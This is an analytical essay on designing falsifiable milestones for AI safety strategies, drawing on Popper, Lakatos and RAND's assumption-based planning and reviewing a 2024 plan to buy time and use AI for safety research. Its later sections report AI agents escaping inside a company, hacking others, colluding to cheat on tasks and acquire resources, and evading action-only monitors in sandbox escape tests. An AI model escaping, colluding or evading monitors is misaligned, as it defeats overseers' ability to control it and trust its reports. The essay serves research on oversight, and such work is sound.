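# Falsifiable intermediate milestones in AI safety strategies

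## What makes a milestone capable of counting against a plan

An AI safety strategy is a set of actions that its authors expect to lead to a safe outcome from advanced AI, together with the assumptions those actions depend on. AI companies, research institutes and individual writers have published such strategies. Some describe how a company will test and restrain its own models, some would have governments slow or halt development, and some are mainly forecasts with suggestions for how to prepare. The dangers they address include AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, even to the point of disempowering or killing everyone. Most of these strategies concern systems more powerful than today's, so nobody can yet judge them by their results.

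A milestone is any dated, observable intermediate result that a plan names, such as a published tool, a level of AI capability or a new law. It is falsifiable if an outsider could recognise its failure and if that failure would lower confidence in the plan. Many milestones fail the second condition because they have almost no bearing on whether the plan will work, even though anyone can check them.

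### Why AI strategies get so little feedback

Engineers usually learn from failures they can survive. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives car safety as the model case. Researchers test a design, try another if the test goes badly, and can be fairly confident in the design if it goes well. He wishes AI safety research worked this way, but worries that dangerous systems may look safer than they are.

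A whole strategy is harder to test than a single model, because very powerful AI will arrive only once. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so they could fix faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, expects mistakes with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be just as impossible to correct, because if it turns against humanity and wins, nobody will be left to try again.

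In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) accepts that the victims of an existential failure learn nothing from it, which is true by definition of any existential risk. He distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that lower-stakes tests cannot teach people enough beforehand. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt after learning what they needed in safer conditions. Carlsmith also points out that any action is a "critical try" with respect to an assumption whose falsehood would be disastrous. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try if you assume it isn't poisoned, but nobody worries because that assumption is so well supported. A strategy depends on a number of such assumptions, most of them far less well supported.

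Yudkowsky's complaint is that people may learn too little from weaker systems, not that they learn nothing. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers and a good grasp of the physics, but still lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to reach orbit, probably because fuel vapours had built up in its pipes over eleven months of flight. The disagreement is therefore about how far evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones, and early milestones cannot settle it. They can still show that a plan is already failing under easy conditions.

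### Deliverables, predictions and triggers

Suppose a company intends to build much more capable models and to rely on audits to catch any that pursue goals they hide from their developers. The plan assumes that auditors can find these hidden goals. If they can't, the plan needs a significant change. The company might publish three milestones.

- A deliverable, which is something the planner undertakes to produce: "By June 2027 we will release a toolkit for auditing models."
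- A prediction, which concerns the world outside the planner's control: "By the end of 2027, outside teams using any published method will find the hidden goal in at least 16 of 20 test models." An independent institute trains the test models and plants a goal in each.
- A trigger, which is a condition that commits the planner to an action named in advance: "If an auditor finds a hidden goal in one of our own models, we will stop training larger ones until we can explain it."

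Deliverables mostly measure effort and punctuality. A company that promises a toolkit by a certain date can keep that promise with one that finds nothing. Missing the deadline would be a little more informative, since the work may have proved harder than the company expected, but an outsider cannot easily tell that apart from a budget change.

The trigger has a different weakness, which is that neither outcome would count against the assumption that auditing works. A year in which auditors report no hidden goals is consistent with the models having none and with the auditors being unable to find them. If an auditor does find one and the company keeps training, outsiders learn something important about the company's willingness to keep its word, but the successful audit supports the assumption about auditing.

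Of these, only the prediction can count against the plan. If the teams find 7 of the 20 goals, the company has a reason to doubt that audits will protect it. But a prediction that nearly everyone expects to come true, whatever strategy they favour, can hardly count against this one. An example is "AI models will be more capable at the end of 2027 than they are now."

### What a falsifiable milestone has to contain

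The audit prediction needs six things before a miss can do any damage to the plan:

- An observable quantity. Here it is the number of planted goals that the teams find. "Auditing methods are maturing" gives nobody anything to count.
- A threshold. Without the figure of 16, the company could describe 7 out of 20 as an encouraging start.
- A date. Without one, every failure is only a delay.
- A resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the milestone was met and from which source. The institute's published report might decide, and a team might have to state the goal in writing, with no credit for a vague suspicion. The planner must write this down before the result is in, and somebody else should apply it. Otherwise the planner is self-grading.
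- A link to a named assumption, in this case that auditors can find hidden goals.
- A stated consequence of failure. The company might promise that, after a miss, it will no longer treat a clean audit as sufficient grounds for training its next model. The consequence need not be abandoning the plan.

Turning a vague worry into a testable question takes work. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, mostly AI specialists, about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They give "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as an example of an unusable question, because people could disagree about what counts as "major" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model). For the fear that automated administration might strip people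 of basic freedoms, they set numerical thresholds. The answer is yes if, for instance, AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The question writers also imagined cases in which a question would resolve "yes" even though the thing they cared about had not happened, and the reverse. A planner could do the same in an afternoon. When a threshold made the answer nearly certain, the writers moved it.

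### How much a miss should count

The reason for moving such thresholds is simple arithmetic. Suppose the company thinks its auditing assumption is 50% likely to be true. It thinks the milestone is 90% likely to be met if the assumption is true, and 60% likely if it is false, because auditors might do well on planted goals but fail on real ones.

In 200 hypothetical cases, the assumption is true in 100 and false in 100. The teams miss the milestone in 10 of the true cases and 40 of the false ones. The assumption is true in 10 of those 50 misses, so a miss should lower confidence in it from 50% to 20%. The teams hit the milestone in the other 150 cases, and the assumption is true in 90 of them, so a hit raises confidence only to 60%.

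How far an observation should shift the odds that an assumption is true depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the assumption is true divided by its probability if the assumption is false. If a miss has a 10% chance of happening when the assumption is true and a 40% chance when it is false, the ratio is one quarter. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so even odds become one to four, a probability of 20%.

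Now suppose the test is easier, so that the milestone is 85% likely even if the assumption is false. A miss happens in 10 of the true cases and 15 of the false ones, so it lowers confidence only to 40%. A hit raises confidence to about 51%, so the company would learn almost nothing from a success. The table adds a much harder test for comparison. Its last column gives the average size of the change in confidence, weighted by the probabilities of a hit and a miss.

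| Chance of a hit if the assumption is true | Chance of a hit if it is false | Confidence after a miss | Confidence after a hit | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 15 points |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 91% | 22.5 points |

A miss is the strongest evidence against an assumption when the assumption made success nearly certain, and a hit is the strongest evidence for it when success would otherwise have been very surprising. A milestone can have one of these properties without the other, and a planner who mainly wants to know when to stop should look for milestones like the one in the top row. The percentages are guesses, but a planner who has to write "90%" and "85%" next to each other will probably notice, before spending a year on the test, that success is almost as likely if the assumption is false.

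McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure this for real questions. They asked eight forecasters, nearly all of them "superforecasters" with strong records of accuracy, how each answer would shift their estimate of extinction risk, and weighted each shift by how likely they thought the answer was. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Even so, the question about automated administration would remove only about 3.6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, and the best of the popular questions only 0.28%. Snap judgements from eight people cannot support figures that precise, but the general pattern is easy to believe, because people follow questions that interest them, whether or not the answers would change their minds about anything else.

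A single milestone may resolve little of a disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for observations by 2030 that would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves autonomously and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the worried group, so either result could count against one side's view. The participants still expected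 the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, which earlier milestones could not settle.

### Risky predictions and convenient excuses

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim should be able to fail, and used this requirement to separate science from pseudoscience. *Science as Falsification* (Popper, 1963) contrasts two episodes from 1919. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the Sun would appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could have refuted it by finding no shift during an eclipse. In the other episode, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper concluded that a theory that can explain every case gets no support from any of them, and that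 real support requires people to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

Optimists and pessimists about AI can both fall into Adler's habit of counting every result as support for their view. An optimist may take a well-behaved model as proof that safety training works, and a misbehaving one as a warning that will help fix the problem. A pessimist may take the misbehaving model as proof of danger, and the well-behaved one as a sign that it has learned to hide. Any of these readings may be correct in a particular case, but someone who interprets both outcomes as support for their view has stopped learning from how models behave.

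Popper's test has a well-known difficulty, called the Duhem–Quine problem after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. Quine. A theory yields a prediction only together with other assumptions. For example, astronomers cannot predict what they will see in the night sky from Newton's laws alone; they also need the positions and masses of the planets. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) held that statements face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others.

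Planners are often tempted to explain away a missed milestone. If the teams find only 7 of the 20 goals, the company can say that the methods needed another year, that planted goals are harder to detect than natural ones, or that the best teams did not take part. Any of these might be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts two cases from astronomy that looked alike before they were resolved. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift during the year, but nobody could detect this for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, until better instruments found the shift in 1838. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and an unseen body might have explained it, but no such body existed and Newton's theory was at fault.

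Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, accepted that scientists may protect a theory from an awkward result, and proposed to judge them by how they repair it. A repair is progressive if the amended theory predicts something new and unexpected, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it only explains away the failure. Lakatos thought Marxists had come to make degenerating repairs, because they explained each failed forecast after the event and predicted nothing new. If the company fails the audit, it might respond that planted goals are unusually hard to find. This is a respectable repair if the company goes on to predict, with a number and a date, that the same teams will do much better on goals that arise in ordinary training, and they do. Asking for another year is a poor repair, especially if the company has already asked once.

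Lakatos's standard is a slow guide for planners, though. He conceded that checking the new predictions may take an indefinite time, and that scientists recognise a failure as decisive only in hindsight, once a better theory exists. Astronomers could wait until 1838, but a company deciding whether to train its next model has perhaps a few months.

In practice, the planner can address this by writing down, before the result is in, which assumption a miss will count against and which excuses will be allowed. The audit company could state that a score below 12 counts against auditing itself, that a score from 12 to 15 counts as lateness and allows a single one-year extension, and that the test is void only if the institute finds that the planted goals never took hold, so that there was nothing to detect. Quine's point still stands, since the company could abandon these rules afterwards. But a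 planner who says after a miss that success was never likely by 2027 is lowering the original 90%, and outsiders can see this because that figure was already published. If it drops to 60%, the same as the chance of success with the assumption false, the miss is no longer evidence against the assumption.

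## Assumption-based planning at RAND: finding the assumptions and the signs that they are failing

Before planners can say which assumption a missed milestone would count against, they have to know what the plan assumes, and most plans leave their assumptions unstated. In 1987, James Dewar and Morlie Levin, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, started to develop a way of finding those assumptions. They were helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise in planning up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward and planning for the future that resulted. RAND's researchers doubted that trends would hold for 30 years, and once the Cold War had ended they considered trends useful only in the short term.

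*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Dewar refined it in a 2002 book of the same name. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, picks out the ones most likely to cause trouble, and defines signposts that would show them failing. The planner then devises shaping actions to protect the assumptions and hedging actions to prepare for their failure.

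### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

RAND counts as an assumption any assertion about the future on which the plan rests. Planners state some of these openly, often because a superior has told them to. The unstated ones are harder to find and more dangerous, and RAND's researchers looked for them in several ways:

- They asked what each choice implied about the world. An army that stresses attack over defence presumably expects conditions in which attacking pays. A promise to produce excellent soldiers implies nothing, because no army would aim for bad ones. A company's promise to develop AI responsibly is uninformative for the same reason.
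- They looked for missing fallbacks. If a plan leans heavily on something and never discusses what to do without it, the planner is probably assuming that it will be there.
- They matched actions to reasons. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, rearranged a later Army plan so that each action stood next to the assumption that justified it. Actions left without a partner pointed to hidden assumptions.
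- They showed the list to other people, with a note that these were all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A newcomer will often add one that seems too obvious to have been left out.

A plan can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a manufacturer that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The company now depends on new equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which had been a concern before.

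The second step is to narrow the list to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require a significant change in the plan. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent a great deal preparing to do so, but it could have fought alone without changing its operations much. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Finding the vulnerable assumptions requires a list of possible events, including ones nobody expects, and outsiders may be better at compiling it than the organisation's own staff. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity.

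### From assumption to action in Army 21

RAND examined the Army's draft doctrine of September 1990, which looked about 15 years ahead. The researchers read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. Eight were implicit, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle. The doctrine would be in serious trouble without them.

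To find out what could break these assumptions, RAND asked 16 experts, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. RAND wanted the questions because people ask about things they think may have changed. One question was whether there had been big breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport. Such breakthroughs could make the long-range weapons useless, so the assumption was vulnerable as well as load-bearing.

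RAND defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. At a three-day workshop, Army participants worked out what would show that the long-range weapons were losing their value. Their signposts included public demonstrations of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, and its arrival in foreign armies. Military planners know roughly how long a demonstrated technology takes to become a weapon in service, so they could use the first demonstration to estimate when that would happen.

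The main shaping action was to fund enough research into countermeasures, and into ways of defeating those countermeasures, to keep the weapons effective. Dewar and colleagues concede that this looks obvious, but the exercise connected a research budget to the doctrine that depended on it. They also warn that the first clear sign that the assumption was failing might be a war in which the weapons failed, much as anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. That possibility was a reason to start hedging at once.

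Hedging takes more work, because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed, draw up a new plan for that world, and pick out the parts that cannot wait. Workshop participants did this for the assumption that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining global stability. They imagined a world in which the United Nations relied on regional armies to keep the peace and the US Army worked mostly at home. They redesigned the Army around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic help and training, and regular troops to train the reserves. They preferred this world to the present one, so they chose shaping actions to bring it about.

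The participants had much more trouble with signposts. Despite a concerted effort, they could not name a single event that would clearly signal the change. One UN intervention might be a one-off, and even intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for argument. An AI strategy that depends on governments will often run into the same difficulty, because a country can sign a declaration on AI safety and fund an institute without intending to restrain its own companies.

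Dewar and colleagues take a shorter example from Peter Schwartz's account of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which used its own planning methods. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally limited the Soviet share of their market to 35%, and better relations could end the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and listed people who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Shell had hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and by refusing to overpay for oil fields and other companies. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

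### Warning time

A signpost helps only if it appears long enough before the failure for the response to take effect. Dewar and colleagues therefore ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the response would take. The planner can wait for the signpost if there will be enough warning, but should consider acting now if there will be some warning but too little. With no warning, waiting is still reasonable if the response is quick enough to help after the failure.

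In one RAND example, an assumption looks safe for 25 years and the response takes eight, so the organisation can wait up to 17 years before acting. In another, the assumption looks safe for 20 years but the response also takes 20, so the organisation has to begin today.

A signpost can appear too late for the planned response, as an AI example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government's plan assumes that AI companies will keep voluntarily publishing the results of their safety tests. If they stop, the government intends to pass a law requiring them to publish, which takes 18 months. The signpost is a leading company releasing a model without its test results, and this happens nine months before the other companies stop publishing. If the government waits for the signpost before it starts work on the law, the law will pass nine months after the assumption has failed.

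It could start on the law now. It could also look for an earlier sign, such as test reports getting shorter, which might appear 20 months ahead. But companies shorten reports for many reasons, so the sign would be fairly common even if the assumption were sound, and its likelihood ratio would be closer to one. Or it could hedge by drafting the bill and holding hearings in advance, so that only six months of work remain once the signpost appears. That leaves three months to spare, which officials could easily use up arguing about whether one missing report means anything. Fixing the resolution criterion beforehand would help because time spent agreeing that a signpost has appeared reduces the warning time.

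### Does the method improve results?

Its developers offer a handful of case reports as evidence for assumption-based planning. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove the value of a planning method, and that following one plan for years would not prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. They proposed asking whether planners found the method useful, and by that measure they called it a success. This is a weak test, since planners may like a method because it makes discussions orderly.

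By 2002 all four main branches of the US military had used assumption-based planning, as had at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises this prevented. He describes a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had properly done so, and Dewar judges that it was neither fully prepared nor entirely surprised. He also reports that the Army changed a draft doctrine after RAND pointed out that it assumed a continuing American lead in long-range weapons. Neither case shows that the method left the organisation better off.

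The Force XXI study gives a more modest impression of what the method usually finds. Dewar and colleagues identified the Army's weakness in operations other than war as the biggest vulnerability, but they acknowledge that the Army already knew about it well. Writing down a known problem next to a plan that doesn't address it may still be worth an afternoon's work, but it is a much smaller achievement than discovering a problem nobody had thought of.

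### Where it is likely to fall short

The military historian Antulio Echevarria uses the years before 1914 to argue that fast technological change makes signposts harder to read. In *Tomorrow's Army* (Echevarria, 1998), he describes signposts in such periods as "myriad, conflicting, and at times almost invisible". European armies assumed that enough firepower would get attackers across ground under enemy fire. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 might have exposed the error, but Japanese attacks often succeeded when they had enough artillery and machine-gun support. The assumption still looked sound several weeks into the First World War. Echevarria adds that technology can change faster than an institution makes decisions, which is the warning-time problem again. He also notes that shaping and hedging compete for the same money. Armies that spent heavily on better guns had little left to develop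 other ways of breaking through a defence.

A hedge can also undermine the shaping action it accompanies. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where the right course is to stand your ground and look fierce, and backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack. A government negotiating a limit on AI training could easily undermine the talks by stockpiling chips in case they fail.

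Another weakness is that the method considers failures one at a time. With n vulnerable assumptions there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of failures, or 15 for four assumptions and 1,023 for ten. RAND's researchers reasonably decided that examining them all would paralyse the planners, so they considered only combinations with clearly special effects. AI strategies may often have such combinations. A sudden jump in capabilities could break three assumptions in the same month: that auditors can keep up, that rivals are far behind and that legislators have time.

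The method also needs a plan that makes hard choices. RAND tried it on a ranked list of everything the Army would buy if it had unlimited money, and got only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost any future. Many AI strategies resemble that list. A document that recommends more safety research, better security, international cooperation and continued innovation, without saying which should take priority when they conflict, has few testable assumptions.

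The most awkward problem in applying the method to AI is that it depends on an organisation whose leaders can change the plan. Planners identify the threats and propose actions, and leaders decide which to take. Someone who writes an AI strategy may have no authority over the companies and governments meant to carry it out. If a signpost appears, the writer can revise the document, but nobody else has to do anything. Naming who will monitor each signpost, as RAND advises, helps a little, but a writer without authority would also have to name who is expected to act on it and find out whether they agree to do so.

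*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes close to applying the first part of the method to AI. It cites Dewar's book and extracts the assumptions of five American governance proposals, including OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk and SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Four of the five assume that the government has enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards. Four also assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, although earlier research had found that auditors often lacked independence and clear standards.

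Narayanan and colleagues suggest that policymakers invest in conditions that several proposals share, such as channels for sharing information. Such investment would amount to a shaping action. They do not define signposts for any of the assumptions. They also leave out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discuss the order of their measures. Without that order and an estimate of how long each measure takes, nobody can tell whether a warning would come in time.

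## The 2024 plan to buy time and use AI for safety research: assumptions tested only in hindsight

In 2024 many AI safety researchers were following a strategy that relied on many assumptions but didn't specify how to tell whether they were holding up. Nobody seems to have set the strategy out in one document at the time. A later account is *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts published in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers discuss their work. Its author contributed to METR's original proposal for company safety policies, on which much of the strategy depended. The author thinks that an AI catastrophe has not yet become both likely and impossible for the safety community to prevent, but that a good deal of the 2024 plan has failed. The author wrote the posts quickly, described the plan as one person had understood it, and listed its assumptions only after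 the events that tested them.

### Buying time, borrowing labour, finding solutions

The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time. AI companies would promise to pause if their models became too dangerous for the protections they had, and governments might set "red lines" of their own. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get so far ahead that it could spend many months of its lead on safety.
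2. Get useful research out of AI. Companies would build models strong enough to help with research but not too strong to supervise. The methods of supervision could be improvised. They only had to last until models could double or triple researchers' productivity.
3. Turn that help into technical and policy solutions for much more powerful AI. The author thinks people put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise all the way.

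The author lists four key assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for conditional promises that allowed a pause once the danger was plain.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) without help from AI.
- Researchers could find ways to get a lot of useful work from fairly weak AI systems, even if those ways later stopped working.
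- Researchers could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI, even if AI was only reliable on tasks that are easy to specify or check.

None of these assumptions has a number or a date, but people acted on them by joining Anthropic, building tests for dangerous capabilities, developing ways of supervising existing models, and exploring interpretability in the hope that AI could later take over the work.

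One commenter objected that this was the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had put much of its effort into keeping other plans alive. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a history in *Against SURA* (2026) that partly supports the objection. (SURA is his acronym for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.) He recalls that until about 2023 most of the community thought a global pause unlikely and prepared to make the best of a race. After ChatGPT caught the public's attention, they put more resources into getting a pause. So the plan's failures count against one influential circle, and people outside it had been pursuing other plans.

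### How the assumptions had fared by December 2026

The promises to pause go back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, test for them, and pause if its protections fell behind. METR thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. It also hoped that outsiders would then compare the policies, and that "at some point" several developers would have versions shown to work in practice. Only the first hope had even a rough deadline, and it set no threshold for "reasonably strong", so people could argue indefinitely about whether the policy OpenAI published that December qualified.

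*Have we already lost?* concludes that METR's vision now looks unlikely to work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote less strict policies than Anthropic's, and many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model. The paper argues that by early 2026 xAI had plausibly broken its own policy, and even Anthropic had loosened its policy. METR had warned by late October 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, so this outcome should not have been very surprising.

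The other half of that assumption, that governments would not halt AI development soon, has held so far. But politicians may have been easier to persuade than the plan's supporters expected. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) writes that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. Lawmakers risk little by adding their names to a campaign, and British lawmakers have limited power over American companies. Still, the plan's supporters could have tested their pessimism about politics with some emails and meetings.

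Two of the assumptions whose failure most troubles the author were not on the list. One was that there would be enough time. By 2026 the author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, partly because METR had found that the tasks AI can complete were getting steadily longer. The other was that the US government would at least not stand in the way. The author says the Trump administration opposed or revoked many of the measures that had looked promising in 2024, and made international cooperation harder by antagonising allies.

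RAND's search for unstated assumptions would probably have found the one about the US government. It was clear in mid-2024 that the presidency might change hands in November, and the Republican platform that July promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation was a very clear signpost, and it came 15 months before the retrospective.

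In April 2026 the author's best news was about supervision. Improvised methods had lasted longer than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and at least OpenAI's models wrote out their reasoning fairly honestly, so people could monitor it. Nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a company's internal work. The author added that written reasoning might easily stop being useful.

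Much of this looked worse by the end of the year. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list incidents from that summer: AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July, and groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These writers campaign for a halt to AI development and have a motive to stress such events, but they are hard to reconcile with the April picture.

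The evidence on monitoring comes from people with less of a stake in that argument. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning reveals. Better pretraining strengthens the first, and later stages of training can strengthen the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

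The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to erode without intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that when testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

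This refutes the assumption about getting useful work from weak AI only if the methods failed before models could double or triple research productivity, because the plan allowed them to fail after that. Nobody agreed in 2024 on how to measure that productivity, so neither supporters nor critics can show whether the methods lasted long enough.

The plan was far too cautious about AI's ability to solve checkable problems. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain type in one function lie on a single line. Claude, the company's AI, did raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the whole hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder,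 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. One OpenAI release in October contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of these results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Alignment researchers have very few precisely stated questions for AI to work on, whereas mathematicians had thousands ready. For example, "Will this model stay honest when nobody can check its work?" has no accepted formal statement. According to the retrospective, several ambitious research programmes aimed to state such questions rigorously, including interpretability and the Alignment Research Center's work on getting models to reveal what they know, but none has paid off in a big way. AI has become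 very good at the kind of task the plan was meant to give it, but researchers still struggle to state their own problems that precisely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a related gap, in which progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee AI.

The author also saw Anthropic's position as good news. In 2024 many people doubted that the company could keep up with rivals that had much more computing power, but by 2026 its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. The downside, in the author's view, is that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, so its mistakes could become the whole field's. Some commenters thought this exaggerated the community's dependence on one company.

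Anthropic's success makes the plan's alternative way of buying time more plausible. In Alexander's version, the leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use that time for alignment research with their most advanced models. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as racing to win. His objection points to a serious difficulty in writing milestones, because a company that will eventually use its lead for safety and one that never will may behave identically until the last few months. A company could provide some earlier evidence of its intentions by giving up a few weeks of its lead on a less important model.

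### Three assumptions rewritten as predictions

The table shows three of the plan's assumptions rewritten as predictions that somebody could have published in June 2024. The predictions and their numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Promises to pause | Monitoring | Specifying the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Companies will keep conditional promises to pause | Ways of supervising AI will keep working as models improve | Researchers can state alignment problems precisely enough to give them to AI |
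| Observable | The halting conditions published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The share of forbidden actions that the best available monitor catches, seeing only actions, when testers tell the newest models to evade it | Five outside judges' verdicts on AI-written solutions to 20 published alignment problems |
| Threshold | No company removes its condition or widens the exemptions | The share stays within five percentage points of its 2024 level | For at least 15 problems, four or more judges agree on whether the solution works |
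| Date | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026, with a test every year | 31 December 2025 |
| Resolution criterion | Two outside lawyers compare archived versions of the policies | A government institute runs the tests and publishes the figures | The judges write their verdicts separately and an independent institute publishes them |
| Consequence of a miss | Planners stop counting on voluntary pauses and move staff and money to legislation | Planners stop treating monitored AI labour as safe and pay for other kinds of oversight | Planners stop relying on AI to solve alignment and assign more people to stating the problems |

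The prediction about promises would have failed by April 2025, when OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Checking would have taken little effort, since METR's *Published company policies* gathers such documents in one place. Noticing the failure then would have given planners an extra year to press for laws before Anthropic's retreat made the problem obvious.

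Suppose a planner in 2024 gave even odds that the companies' promises would produce a real pause when one was needed. If the promises would work, their wording might have had an 85% chance of surviving until mid-2026. If they wouldn't, it might still have had a 50% chance, because a company gives up very little by leaving a promise in place until the promise constrains it. On these guesses, the change in wording lowers the planner's confidence from 50% to 23%. If all three companies had left their policies unchanged, confidence would have risen only to 63%, which should not have greatly reassured the planner.

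The monitoring prediction would have come due at the end of 2026 and probably failed. AISI's December findings suggest this, although its tests were not designed around the prediction's threshold. The final result would have come too late to help much, but the yearly tests might have shown a decline in 2025. AISI reports tracking the relevant properties since May 2026. Tracking them from 2024 would have provided a baseline from before the agent incidents.

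The prediction about specifying problems remains untested because nobody held the contest. Organising it would have been useful in itself, since someone would have had to write down 20 alignment problems in 2024, which the plan's neglected third step required anyway. If the organisers had managed only six, they would have learned something from that before the judging began.

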